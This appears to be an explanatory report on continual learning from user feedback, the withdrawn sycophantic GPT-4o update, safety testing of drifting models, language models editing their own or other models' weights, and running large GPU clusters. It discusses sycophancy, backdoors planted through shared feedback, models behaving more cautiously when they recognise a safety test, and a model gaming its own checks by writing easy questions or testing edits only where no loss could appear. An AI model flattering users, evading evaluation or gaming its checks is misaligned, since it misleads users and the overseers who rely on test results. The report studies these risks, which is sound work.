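Qwen3-8B was trained on 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. In each scenario, it had to follow several complex rules while another model, playing a hostile user, tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. A program checked whether Qwen3-8B had followed the rules, and the result determined its reward. Some common forms of reinforcement learning would not work here because they compare several attempts at the same task, and a live conversation happens only once.

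Fallah and colleagues compared three ways of updating the adapter with simply placing past examples in the prompt. REINFORCE++ and PPO are established policy-gradient methods that learn from the score. In self-distillation, the model sees feedback in words on its own answer and reassesses the answer in that light, and the update moves the model towards the reassessment. The figures are averages over nine runs:

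| Method | Success on later scenarios (%) | Success on all scenarios at the end (%) | Loss on earlier scenarios (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2 | – |
| Past examples in the prompt | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

The first column of results is the fairer test, because the final score includes scenarios on which the model had trained.

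The system gets this much from so few conversations by reusing each one in many updates. It corrects for a conversation's age with the probability ratio described above and caps the ratio's effect. With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the age limit rose from 1 to 5 to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. Self-distillation still worked at 50. Cursor can discard stale data because it receives millions of new data points, whereas a small deployment has to reuse what it has and accept some risk of instability.

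The result is promising but narrow, because the task had a clear right answer that a program could check and no real user took part. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype. A deployment with a hundred conversations and noisy human reactions would give the model much less to learn from.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user approval making a model's behaviour worse. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

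The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

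The tests before release did not detect the problem. The model scored well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some in-house experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the trial relied on the same sort of approval that had helped to cause it.

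OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the old version on Monday. A service that replaced its model every five hours would go through about 14 checkpoints in three days. Once its staff recognised a slow-building fault like this one, they would have to work out which of those checkpoints to restore.

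Afterwards OpenAI said that it would:

- treat faults of behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on trials by its experts;
- consider an extra trial phase for volunteers;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. The company's own later measurements, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the next major model, suggest progress. On a fixed set of test prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget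 ér*, a Hungarian press report from PCWPlus, described OpenAI's growing emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

Many users liked the flattery that OpenAI was trying to remove. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many paying customers protested that it brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* attributes much of their attachment to the model's flattering style, even though OpenAI had already withdrawn the April version. Jackson and colleagues reason that if a reward accurately captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Their reasoning is more plausible for code, where a bad edit tends to break something the user can see, than for advice, where a bad answer may please the person who asked.

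### The argument for using deployment data

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel argues that AI companies are wasting their best source of training data. The companies now rely on reinforcement learning in simulated tasks, where models make thousands of attempts at identical copies of the same problem. He argues that this suits coding, but that models have improved more slowly at operating websites, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can't all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, and building faithful copies of websites takes a lot of labour.

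Simulation is even less useful for teaching a model to run a business or win a court case. The outcome may take months or years, and nobody can replay the events to find out which decision mattered. A model could learn these skills only from real work. Patel estimates that a laboratory uses 30 to 50 per cent of its computing power to serve users, and says that none of that computation currently improves the model, even though only deployment reveals what organisations need and which mistakes the model makes when working for them.

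He overstates the waste, since OpenAI has trained on users' ratings and Cursor on their behaviour. But a rating or an accepted edit captures very little of a working session. His examples also require learning from a few long, unrepeatable experiences, whereas Cursor's method averages over a huge number of short ones. CLaaS comes closer to what he has in mind, but on a task where feedback is immediate.

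Patel expects companies to release their best models sooner if they learn to use this data. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. He argues that under continual training, a company that waited that long would lose four months of learning from users.

### Privacy and manipulation

The most useful sessions for training contain customers' code, documents and plans. An update that rewards the model for a good answer also makes the text of that answer more likely, so one customer's material could surface in another's session. Separate weights for each customer would reduce this risk but would be expensive. Patel roughly calculates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 responses at once, and that one person using a private copy might pay over a hundred times as much for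 computing. Large organisations could afford their own version, while individuals would probably share one.

Patel expects many businesses to resist having models trained on their sessions, and AI companies to respond by offering discounts or exclusive access to their best models to customers who agree. Some developers are looking for ways to learn from interactions without training on customer data, which Arjun Karanam of the start-up Trajectory discusses in Sequoia Capital's talk *Continual Learning*.

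Because users share the same weights, feedback from one user can also change what others get. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed a model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Large batches offer some protection, because a few hostile ratings have little effect among millions of honest ones. They protect less well against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. If only the attackers type the phrase, the model gets no honest feedback on how to respond to it. Patel also argues that backdoors are a danger, but gives no experimental evidence of how many interactions an attacker would need.

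### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

Safety test results apply to the weights that the testers examined. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject and correct its suggestions. The assistant passes its tests, but after deployment it drifts away from the version that the testers saw.

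Training on user feedback can make an assistant less safe even when nobody is attacking it. The assistant can become better at exploiting software vulnerabilities by learning from legitimate conversations with security researchers. If most users who object to a refusal have a good reason, it can learn to give way to objections in general. It can also forget its training to refuse harmful requests as easily as anything else it has learned, because no separate part of the network protects that training. It might learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than with ordinary users.

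The essay, published in January 2026, treats continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most capable models. Four months earlier, however, Cursor had described already using it in a specialised product, training Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions. Unlike the imaginary assistant's developers, Cursor checks each Composer checkpoint before release. But CursorBench tests coding, and Jackson and colleagues mention no safety tests.

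Even planned updates change safety scores. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers the version of ChatGPT's default model released on 3 October 2025. The new version scored 0.910 on handling sexually exploitative content, up from 0.785 for the August version, and 0.925 on extremism, down from 0.933. Most scores improved, and the drop on extremism may be noise, but the August scores no longer applied to the model in use. OpenAI published the new scores on 27 October, more than three weeks after the release.

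Patel concludes that governments should inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of mainly before a model's release. With a new checkpoint every five hours, monthly inspectors would examine about one version in 144. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes setting limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, retesting it whenever it exceeds them, and keeping detailed logs of what each update taught it. It also suggests separating the parts of a network that hold safety behaviour from those that learn.

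None of these is ready for use. A drift limit needs a measure of distance, but in the fact-writing experiments two models equally far from the original could be in very different condition. If conversations from continuous testing enter the training data, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The initiative eventually hopes to monitor the internal features that produce a refusal and check after each update that they are still there, but current methods for finding such features assume that the weights are fixed.

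## Models that produce changes to their own weights

In Cursor's loop and in O'Neill's experiments, people decided what the model trained on and how each update worked. Three other experiments let a language model make some of those decisions. In June 2025, researchers at MIT had a model write its own training material. On 2 November 2026, another MIT group reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, had repaired a much smaller model by rewriting some of the smaller model's weights. Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported that an open model had repaired itself in the same way.

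### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

The June 2025 system is SEAL, short for "self-adapting LLMs", which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. It has two nested loops. The inner loop tries out one update:

1. The model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. A program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and those statements.
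3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The share of correct answers becomes the score of the self-edit.

The outer loop uses these scores to train the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each passage, and the program fine-tunes the model on the one that helped most. This is the policy gradient from the previous section with a reward of 1 for the best self-edit and 0 for the rest. The self-edits with zero reward contribute nothing to the gradient, so the update is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best one. Zweiger and colleagues chose this simple method because PPO and GRPO were unstable. Each outer update starts from the weights as they were before the trial, so the model learns how to write self-edits rather than the content of the passages.

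The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a public set of texts with questions. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the passage:

| Training material | One passage at a time (%) | 200 passages in one run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
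| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, which fits O'Neill's later finding that varied wording matters. The outer loop produced about half of the total gain with single passages. When the model learned 200 passages together, the outer loop added only 2.8 of the 11.1 points, and most of the gain came simply from having the model restate the text.

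In a second test, Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, had to solve visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark after seeing a few worked examples. In each self-edit, the model chose how to create more examples, such as by rotating or flipping the grids, and also chose two training settings, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The test used eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each. Before the outer loop, 8 of the 40 self-edits (20 per cent) led to a correct answer, and afterwards 29 did (72.5 per cent). A configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles, but the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings.

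SEAL takes a lot of compute to train because scoring each self-edit requires a small training run. Zweiger and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to train and test the model on one self-edit, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the trials ran one after another. The trials can run in parallel on more GPUs, but each would need more compute with a larger model.

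The model also gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages as the researchers applied self-edits for one new passage after another, though it did not collapse. The reward did not penalise forgetting. The researchers suggest adding a penalty, which would make each trial longer because the program would also have to retest old material.

SEAL comes close to one part of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Its outer loop trains the model to produce better updates, but the model's training material surpassed GPT-4.1's after two rounds, and further rounds added little. The range of possible updates was also narrow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, while SEAL lets the model choose only data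 and settings, which a fixed training procedure then applies.

### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a looping model

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's computer science laboratory dropped the training procedure. They had Astra work on Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model of about 800 million weights that tends to repeat itself. In an initial sample of 96 answers to mathematics problems, 85 reached the 32,768-token limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese press account of their blog post.

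Astra received a Python workspace in which it could read and overwrite the small model's weights and run the model on practice problems, in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to layers 15 and 19. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network keeps for every token and passes from layer to layer. These two layers were adding a pattern, which researchers call a direction, that accompanied the repetition. Astra weakened the pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, Inc. Russia reports.

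| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93 | 33.1 |

These figures suggest that the edit let the model use ability it already had. The share of MATH-500 answers that finished rose by about 60 points, from 7 to 66.9 per cent, more than enough to explain a 40-point rise in the score. The gain on IFEval supports this, since a model that stops looping should improve on any task that requires a finished answer, whether or not it has learned any mathematics.

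The researchers ran a control on Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller Google model that rarely loops. Astra raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent. A Russian press report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), explains that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

A result from one very small model is weak evidence that direct editing can never add ability. Astra also wrote the weights of a network that plays Go, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, so it can create a skill in a simple, single-purpose network. Nobody has shown the same for mathematical reasoning in a language model. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in that article, thinks Astra could do this work only because its training included earlier experiments in which people made such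 edits. If he is right, Astra may be much less capable of fixing faults that nobody has yet described. The researchers published their prompts, Astra's replies, the code it ran and the edited networks, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, so others can examine how it made the edits.

### An open model that edits itself

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that edits its own weights, which the MIT group had left for future work. The model is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. It does the reasoning, and the weights being repaired are its own.

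At the start of a session, the model receives its own graded answers to practice maths problems and the share of answers that ran out of tokens. It then works in a Python workspace where it can read its weights and save replacements. The software blocks gradients, optimisers and internet access. The model may run code up to 200 times and request up to 20 test runs, in which it can either answer practice problems or inspect its hidden states. Edits apply only during these test runs, so the model that writes the code keeps its original weights throughout.

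In a paired test, the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The model sees how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. It is instructed to submit an edit only if fewer answers show the diagnosed failure and accuracy does not fall significantly.

One session shows how this works in practice. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5 per cent of the model's practice answers ran out of tokens, while 96 per cent of those it finished were correct. The model compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken the difference in layer 56, near the end of the network. Further tests showed that this made matters worse. It then moved to layer 8, took the average difference between 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and changed the layer's two output matrices according to

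new W = W − 0.05 × u × uᵀ × W

where W is a matrix and u is the measured direction, scaled to length 1. If the layer used to add 4 units along that direction, it now adds 3.8, and the rest of its output stays the same. All three paired tests favoured the edit, so the model submitted it.

Fan and colleagues evaluated it on 490 problems that had not appeared in any session, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. An edit with no effect would produce a gain that large about 4 times in 100, so this result alone is weak evidence of an improvement.

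Eight sessions with an additional check produced better results. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted it in the other three. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, reports gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points for those three and mentions two earlier sessions that ended without a submission. The smallest gain was not statistically significant. The largest took accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, or about 260 more correct answers out of 3,920. Chance would produce a gain that large less than once in 100,000 tries, so having several attempts does not explain it.

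The best edit added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. This bias helps control how quickly the layer discards earlier text. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens.

As with Astra's repair, the gain seems to come from ability the model already had. In a diagnosis at the 16,384-token limit, the unedited model got 61.7 per cent of the practice problems right and ran out of tokens on 35.2 per cent. About 95 per cent of its finished answers were therefore already correct, so it could improve little except by finishing more often. On the 490 test problems, only 5.6 per cent of its answers were stuck in a loop, so many of the other unfinished answers may just have been long. A higher token limit would probably have let the model finish some of these too, but it would require extra compute for every answer, while an edit requires no more once someone has made it.

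### Whether the gains accumulate

According to the preprint, each of the eight sessions starts from the unedited model, and a submitted edit replaces the previous one instead of adding to it. The final model therefore contains one edit and is 6.6 points better than the original. If the three gains had added together, it would be about 11 points better. The Rio Times also writes that every session started from the original weights, but 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, describes eight successive rounds of improvement.

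The misunderstanding comes from how Fan and colleagues present their results. They write in their abstract that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, and their chart plots the accuracy of the model in use after each one. The plotted accuracy stayed level in the five sessions that ended in a withdrawal, and it never fell because the three submitted edits happened to come in order from worst to best. If the sessions were independent, three edits of different quality would come in that order one time in six.

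Fan and colleagues list running the next session on the edited model as future work. That experiment would bear on recursive self-improvement because it could show whether a model that finishes more of its answers also makes better edits. It could also show that the first edit had already made the easy improvement. Once the token limit no longer cuts off the model's answers, its remaining errors may resemble Gemma's in having no local cause that an edit could remove.

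### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to three smaller models of the Qwen3.5 family, and none improved itself:

- The 2-billion-weight model never tested or changed anything. Nine-tenths of its code failed, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".
- The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 paired tests. In each, the unedited version solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited version none. It kept adding changes until it had altered 240 weight tensors (the matrices and lists that hold the weights), and withdrew them all only at the end.
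- The 9-billion-weight model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, where no loss could appear, and submitted the edit. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

The preprint concludes that the ability emerges with scale, but its comparison between model sizes is uneven. At the 16,384-token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27-billion-weight model also failed to improve itself and withdrew its edit. It succeeded in later sessions with a 4,096-token limit, which made tests quicker. It also had at least ten sessions in all, while each smaller model had one complete session on its own weights. The stronger evidence for a difference is that only the largest model consistently changed course when its tests went badly.

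A repair task allows a fairer comparison of model sizes because each size had one session under the same limits. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of each model with random noise, after which the copy solved no problems. They told the intact model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. The three smaller models failed to raise their copies' scores above zero. The largest found a matrix whose biggest weight was 1,397 times the typical one and capped the extreme values there. Its repaired copy solved 33.0 per cent of new problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the intact model. On six image tests not used in the session, the copy recovered 83 per cent of the intact model's accuracy.

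This fault was unusually easy to spot. In every other matrix the model checked, the largest weight was at most about 162 times the typical size, and weaker noise in the same rows had hardly affected the model. The model also capped weights in 19 healthy matrices. When the researchers applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0 per cent, 22 points higher than with all its changes. An intact model did the reasoning, so the result does not show that a broken model can repair itself.

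### What people still decide

All three experiments hand the content of the change to a model and leave most of the surrounding work to people:

| | SEAL | Astra's edit | The 27-billion-weight model's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Researchers chose the passages and puzzles and wrote the prompts | Researchers chose a model that loops | Researchers chose mathematics and asked for a repair of the failure in the diagnosis |
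| The model's part | Training text, or a choice of data tools and settings | Which weights to change, and how | Which weights to change, how, and whether to submit |
| Grader | Questions and answers supplied with each passage or puzzle | Existing tests with known answers | A program that compares final answers with known ones |
| Compute | 30–45 seconds of training and testing per self-edit | Up to 50 rounds of test runs; 20.3 hours | One GPU for a few hours for each of the largest gains |
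| Decision to keep | A fixed rule that rewards what raises the score | The researchers, after their own tests | The model decides on submission, and the researchers evaluate the result |

The grader is the hardest of these to hand over to the model. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL cannot learn from ordinary documents, because its reward requires questions with known answers. They propose that the model write the questions itself while the text is still in its context. But the model could then raise its score by writing easier questions, so someone would still have to check them.

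The model had more control here than in the other two cases because it made the decision to submit an edit, but Fan and colleagues guided it closely. They instructed the model to study its failed answers first, look for the components responsible, and keep only changes that helped on new problems. They also supplied a function for weakening a direction, which the model used for the layer 8 edit but not for the time-step change that produced the best result.

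Anyone who has to approve a direct edit can see which matrices it alters, because the edit is a short program that names them. A training run, by contrast, changes weights throughout the network. Restoring the old values undoes a direct edit exactly, and Fan and colleagues compare these edits to commits, the recorded changes that programmers can inspect and reverse. But the code does not show how an edit will affect the model's behavior. A reviewer who saw 0.5 added to the same setting in dozens of layers could not tell from the program whether the model would still refuse a dangerous request.

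Fan and colleagues therefore write that every model produced in this way should be evaluated for safety as well as performance and "confirmed by a person before it is used". As The Rio Times observes, their own experiments measured only accuracy and whether answers finished, so a person approving the best edit would have no safety results to consult. The newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

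## Setting up and running a mid-sized cluster: Solar Open's 504 GPUs

Qwen3.5-27B edited itself on a single GPU, but pretraining a large model takes hundreds or thousands. People have to build the cluster, tune the software for it and find out why runs stop. The Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a Korean and English model with 102.6 billion weights, in the second half of 2025. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) covers the model and the tuning of the training software, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the operation of the cluster from August to December. Lablup makes the software that restarted failed runs, so it has a commercial interest in some of the results.

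The cluster had 63 machines with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each, or 504 GPUs. Sixty machines trained the model and three were spares. Five organisations ran it together as part of a South Korean government programme:

- SK Telecom operated the cloud service.
- Upstage developed the model and its training program.
- Lablup supplied Backend.AI, which assigns machines to jobs.
- Nvidia's Korean branch was responsible for the hardware.
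- VAST Data supplied the storage system.

### Problems that small tests missed

Upstage planned to finish pretraining within three months. Its training program processed 4,000 tokens a second when engineers first ran it on the B200s, and they eventually raised this to 7,200. If these figures are per GPU, as the length of the run suggests, 480 GPUs would have needed about 119 days to process the 19.7 trillion tokens at the first speed and 66 days at the second, without interruptions. Upstage could not have met its schedule without the speedup.

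Some of the slowdown appeared only as the cluster grew. Going from 16 machines to 60 cut the speed from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second, because the machines spent more time exchanging gradients. The engineers then divided the 60 machines into six groups of ten. Each group held a complete copy of the model, split across its GPUs, so most of the traffic stayed inside the group, though the groups still averaged their gradients with one another. This grouping brought the speed back to 5,400.

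Other gains came from fixing software faults. One part of the network switched to a more precise number format for a single calculation and never switched back, which slowed everything after it. Correcting this made training 13.7 per cent faster. The B200 was also so new that Triton, a tool that compiles code for GPUs, did not yet support the matching version of Nvidia's software, and the engineers had to patch it by hand. Upstage notes that later releases of PyTorch, the standard training library, fixed several of these problems, so the next team to use the same hardware would have less to do.

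The most serious problem was storage. Initial tests on two to four machines went well, but on 60 machines the program took more than eight hours to load its data and begin training, when it should have taken minutes. Lablup recorded 224 multi-machine sessions over 73 days. At eight hours each, startup alone would have taken 1,792 hours, more than the 1,752 hours in that period.

The cause was that every worker process opened the complete dataset before selecting its own share. With a dataset of 10,000 files, 32 workers on four machines open files 320,000 times in total, and 480 workers on 60 machines do so 4.8 million times. The workers delayed one another by competing for file locks, and their requests overloaded the service that tracks where each file is stored.

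No team could see this from its own records. The program's logs showed only that training started late. The storage system's measurements did not reveal which pattern of requests was slowing it down, and traffic at each machine looked normal at 4 to 10 gibibytes a second. The teams found the explanation when they put the records of the program, job scheduler, network and storage system on one timeline. The program was meant to read large files from beginning to end, but the storage system was receiving many small requests for scattered pieces.

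Upstage changed the program so that each worker opened only the files it needed. The storage system also got new settings for deleting files and reading ahead. Loading then took about eight minutes. Upstage attributes the improvement to its program change, whereas Lablup credits both changes, so it is unclear how much the storage settings contributed.

Lablup concludes that small tests cannot reveal such faults and that no single team could have isolated this one. The first conclusion is well supported, since both the storage fault and the slower gradient exchange appeared only as the cluster grew. An agent running training automatically could miss the same faults if it tested its code on only a few GPUs. To diagnose them, it would need access to several companies' records, and to fix them, it might need permission to change both the training program and the storage system.

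### Ten failures with no common warning

Over 1,294 hours of training, runs ended abnormally 23 times, or about once every 56 hours. Each abnormal ending erased, on average, about an hour of work done since the last checkpoint. If operators knew a machine was about to fail, they could avoid some of this loss by saving a checkpoint and replacing the machine first.

Lablup looked for such warnings in the monitoring data. All 60 machines do the same work at the same time, so a faulty one should stand out. The monitoring system collected 751 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds, including temperature, memory errors, network traffic and the response time of the storage system. About 305 were relevant enough to use in the analysis.

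The analysts found 21 failures of individual machines in 55 days of data. In ten cases, the GPU driver had recorded an error code that identified the machine and the moment of failure, and Lablup compared the measurements for those ten. The other 11 had no such code and were hard to locate automatically. Three were GPU faults, four were machines that slowed down without stopping, and four had unknown causes.

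No measurement stood out consistently across the ten failures. When one machine lost a connection between its GPUs, the number of interrupts its processor handled in 30 seconds dropped from about 300,000 to between 70,000 and 100,000. When another had a memory error, its requests to the storage system suddenly took much longer. The best signal differed even when the same machine failed twice in a similar way.

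Most of these changes appeared only at the moment of failure, so they could help software find the faulty machine but not act in advance. One GPU outside the ten cases deteriorated slowly. Over about 55 days, it replaced 254 faulty memory rows with spare ones, at an accelerating rate, until the machine no longer detected the GPU and staff replaced it. Nvidia advises operators that they can ignore such errors because the hardware corrects them.

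Ten failures are too few to show that no early warning exists. Chance alone would also make some of the roughly 305 measurements look unusual before a failure, and Lablup has not yet tested how many false alarms a live system would raise. Lablup is now training models to look for patterns across several measurements at once.

Meanwhile, operators relied on their own judgement to spot slow machines, because a single one delays all the others in a synchronous 60-machine run. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times a machine was left out of a large job. In most of these cases, operators had deliberately occupied the machine with a small job because they suspected it was slow.

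None of the ten failures with an error code occurred on those three machines, so software that responded only to codes would have left the suspected slow machines in the job. Lablup did not record the speed of each training step, so operators could identify a slow machine only by comparing whole sessions. Recording step speed would be a simple change, and would give an automatic system the information that operators had to infer.

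### Automatic and manual restarts

After a failure, the software could restart a run automatically. It waited ten minutes, requested 60 machines and loaded the last checkpoint. If the attempt failed, it waited and tried again. Lablup calls a series of attempts at the same task a chain, and counts a chain as successful if training resumed after a restart.

| | Automatic restarts | Manual restarts |
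|---|---|---|
| What Lablup counted | 12 chains with 73 attempts | 104 single sessions |
| Successes | 4 chains (33.3%) | 13 sessions (12.5%) |
| Median time between attempts | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Spread of that time | 10 to 11 minutes for the middle half | 0 to 430 minutes |
| Median downtime in successful recoveries | 1.9 hours (4 recoveries) | 3.3 hours (17 recoveries) |

Lablup reports that automatic restarts succeeded 2.7 times as often as manual ones. This does not compare like with like, because a chain could include many attempts and a manual session was only one. If each attempt had an independent 12.5 per cent chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 33 per cent of the time:

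1 − (1 − 0.125)³ = 0.33

Lablup acknowledges that chains have this advantage but still sees structural value in automatic retries.

Counting individual restarts reverses the result. The 73 attempts consisted of 12 first attempts and 61 restarts. If each successful chain ended when training resumed, 4 of the 61 restarts succeeded, or 6.6 per cent, about half the manual rate. One chain accounts for 30 of the failures. Without that chain, 4 of 31 restarts succeeded, or 12.9 per cent, almost the same as the manual rate. The data therefore provide no evidence that an automatic attempt is more likely to work than a manual one.

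The advantage of automatic restarts is that they happen at any hour. An operator who is watching can restart a run within two minutes, but at night or on a weekend the cluster may sit idle until somebody responds. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours. The difference in median downtime is weaker evidence for automatic restarts because only four recoveries were automatic. The manual group also probably contains more of the difficult faults, since people had to take over when automatic restarts failed.

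Restarting works only when the fault was temporary. Three of the four successful chains needed only one restart, and one of them had stopped because of a memory error that disappears when the program starts again. Most of the eight failed chains had software or network faults, such as errors in communication between GPUs, that were still present at each new attempt. In one chain, training had run for 25.4 hours before it stopped, and then 30 restarts in a row failed.

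A restart also fails if the scheduler cannot find the 60 working machines the job needs. The cluster had only three spares, and small jobs often occupied them. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU software licences, so the affected machines could not rejoin the pool and restarts failed for hours. The operators later switched to licences that were not tied to particular machines. An agent might have diagnosed this fault from the logs, but it would have needed authority over the licences to fix it.

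The failed chains used about 35 hours of cluster time, or 2.7 per cent of the training time. (Lablup calls these GPU-hours, but the percentage is correct only for clock hours.) To reduce the waste, Lablup proposes doubling the wait after each failure and choosing the response by error code. The software would restart immediately after a temporary memory error, reset the GPU after a connection error, and call an operator when a GPU disappears from the machine. Lablup also suggests letting a large job displace small ones from the spare machines.

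Despite these interruptions, sessions on 60 machines ran for about 96.6 per cent of the period. The effective training time was lower because each session also included about half an hour of loading the data and the checkpoint, as well as any training repeated after a failure.

### From delivered machines to a working cluster

Both accounts of Solar Open concern a cluster that already existed. To build one, a developer or cloud company needs chips and a site with enough electricity and cooling. Staff then install and cable the machines, update their firmware (the software built into each component), test the network, and run everything at full load to expose weak parts (burn-in). They can install the training software and start a large job only after these steps.

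*From bare metal to a 70B model* (2024), by the AI company Imbue, describes the work from installation onwards. Imbue worked with the data-centre company Voltage Park and the manufacturers to set up 4,088 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 511 machines. The network had 320 switches, and any one of the cluster's more than 12,000 connections could slow down a whole training run.

The team installed an operating system on one machine through a remote console and used that machine to install it on the others over the network. About 10 per cent of the machines failed to start. Some had loose or wrongly connected cables, and others had broken power supplies, faulty drives or missing internal wires.

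More faults appeared when the machines that did start were given real work. Staff fixed most of the GPU errors by sliding the affected 90-kilogram server out of its rack, removing the cables and GPUs, and putting everything back. In about a quarter of the machines, they also had to reseat internal cables, which were easily dislodged during work on the GPUs. Firmware updates fixed other problems, such as hard drives appearing in random order in some machines, which caused the installer to put the operating system on the wrong drive.

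A design error in the network's wiring plan produced eight separate networks instead of one, and staff had to rewire the top level. Many switches then overheated before carrying any data, because gaps in the racks let hot air flow back to the front. Some connections repeatedly failed and recovered, but only under load, so Imbue wrote a program that sent as much data as possible through every port at once. Most ports exceeded 97 per cent of their theoretical capacity, and some switches crashed. The team accepted the ports that were still working at the end of the day and disabled the rest or sent them for repair.

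Imbue could run jobs on 100 to 200 machines while this work continued, so a cluster can be useful before it is complete. To find a faulty machine among 48, the team ran a small job on each of six groups of eight, then regrouped the machines and ran one on each of eight groups of six. If one group failed in each round, the faulty machine was the one in both groups. This took 14 small jobs instead of 48 separate tests, and could also expose faults that appear only when machines work together.

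The team automated much of the later work. Its software checked every machine after a crash, restarted the run on the healthiest ones, disabled faulty network links and filed requests for repairs, which people still had to carry out.

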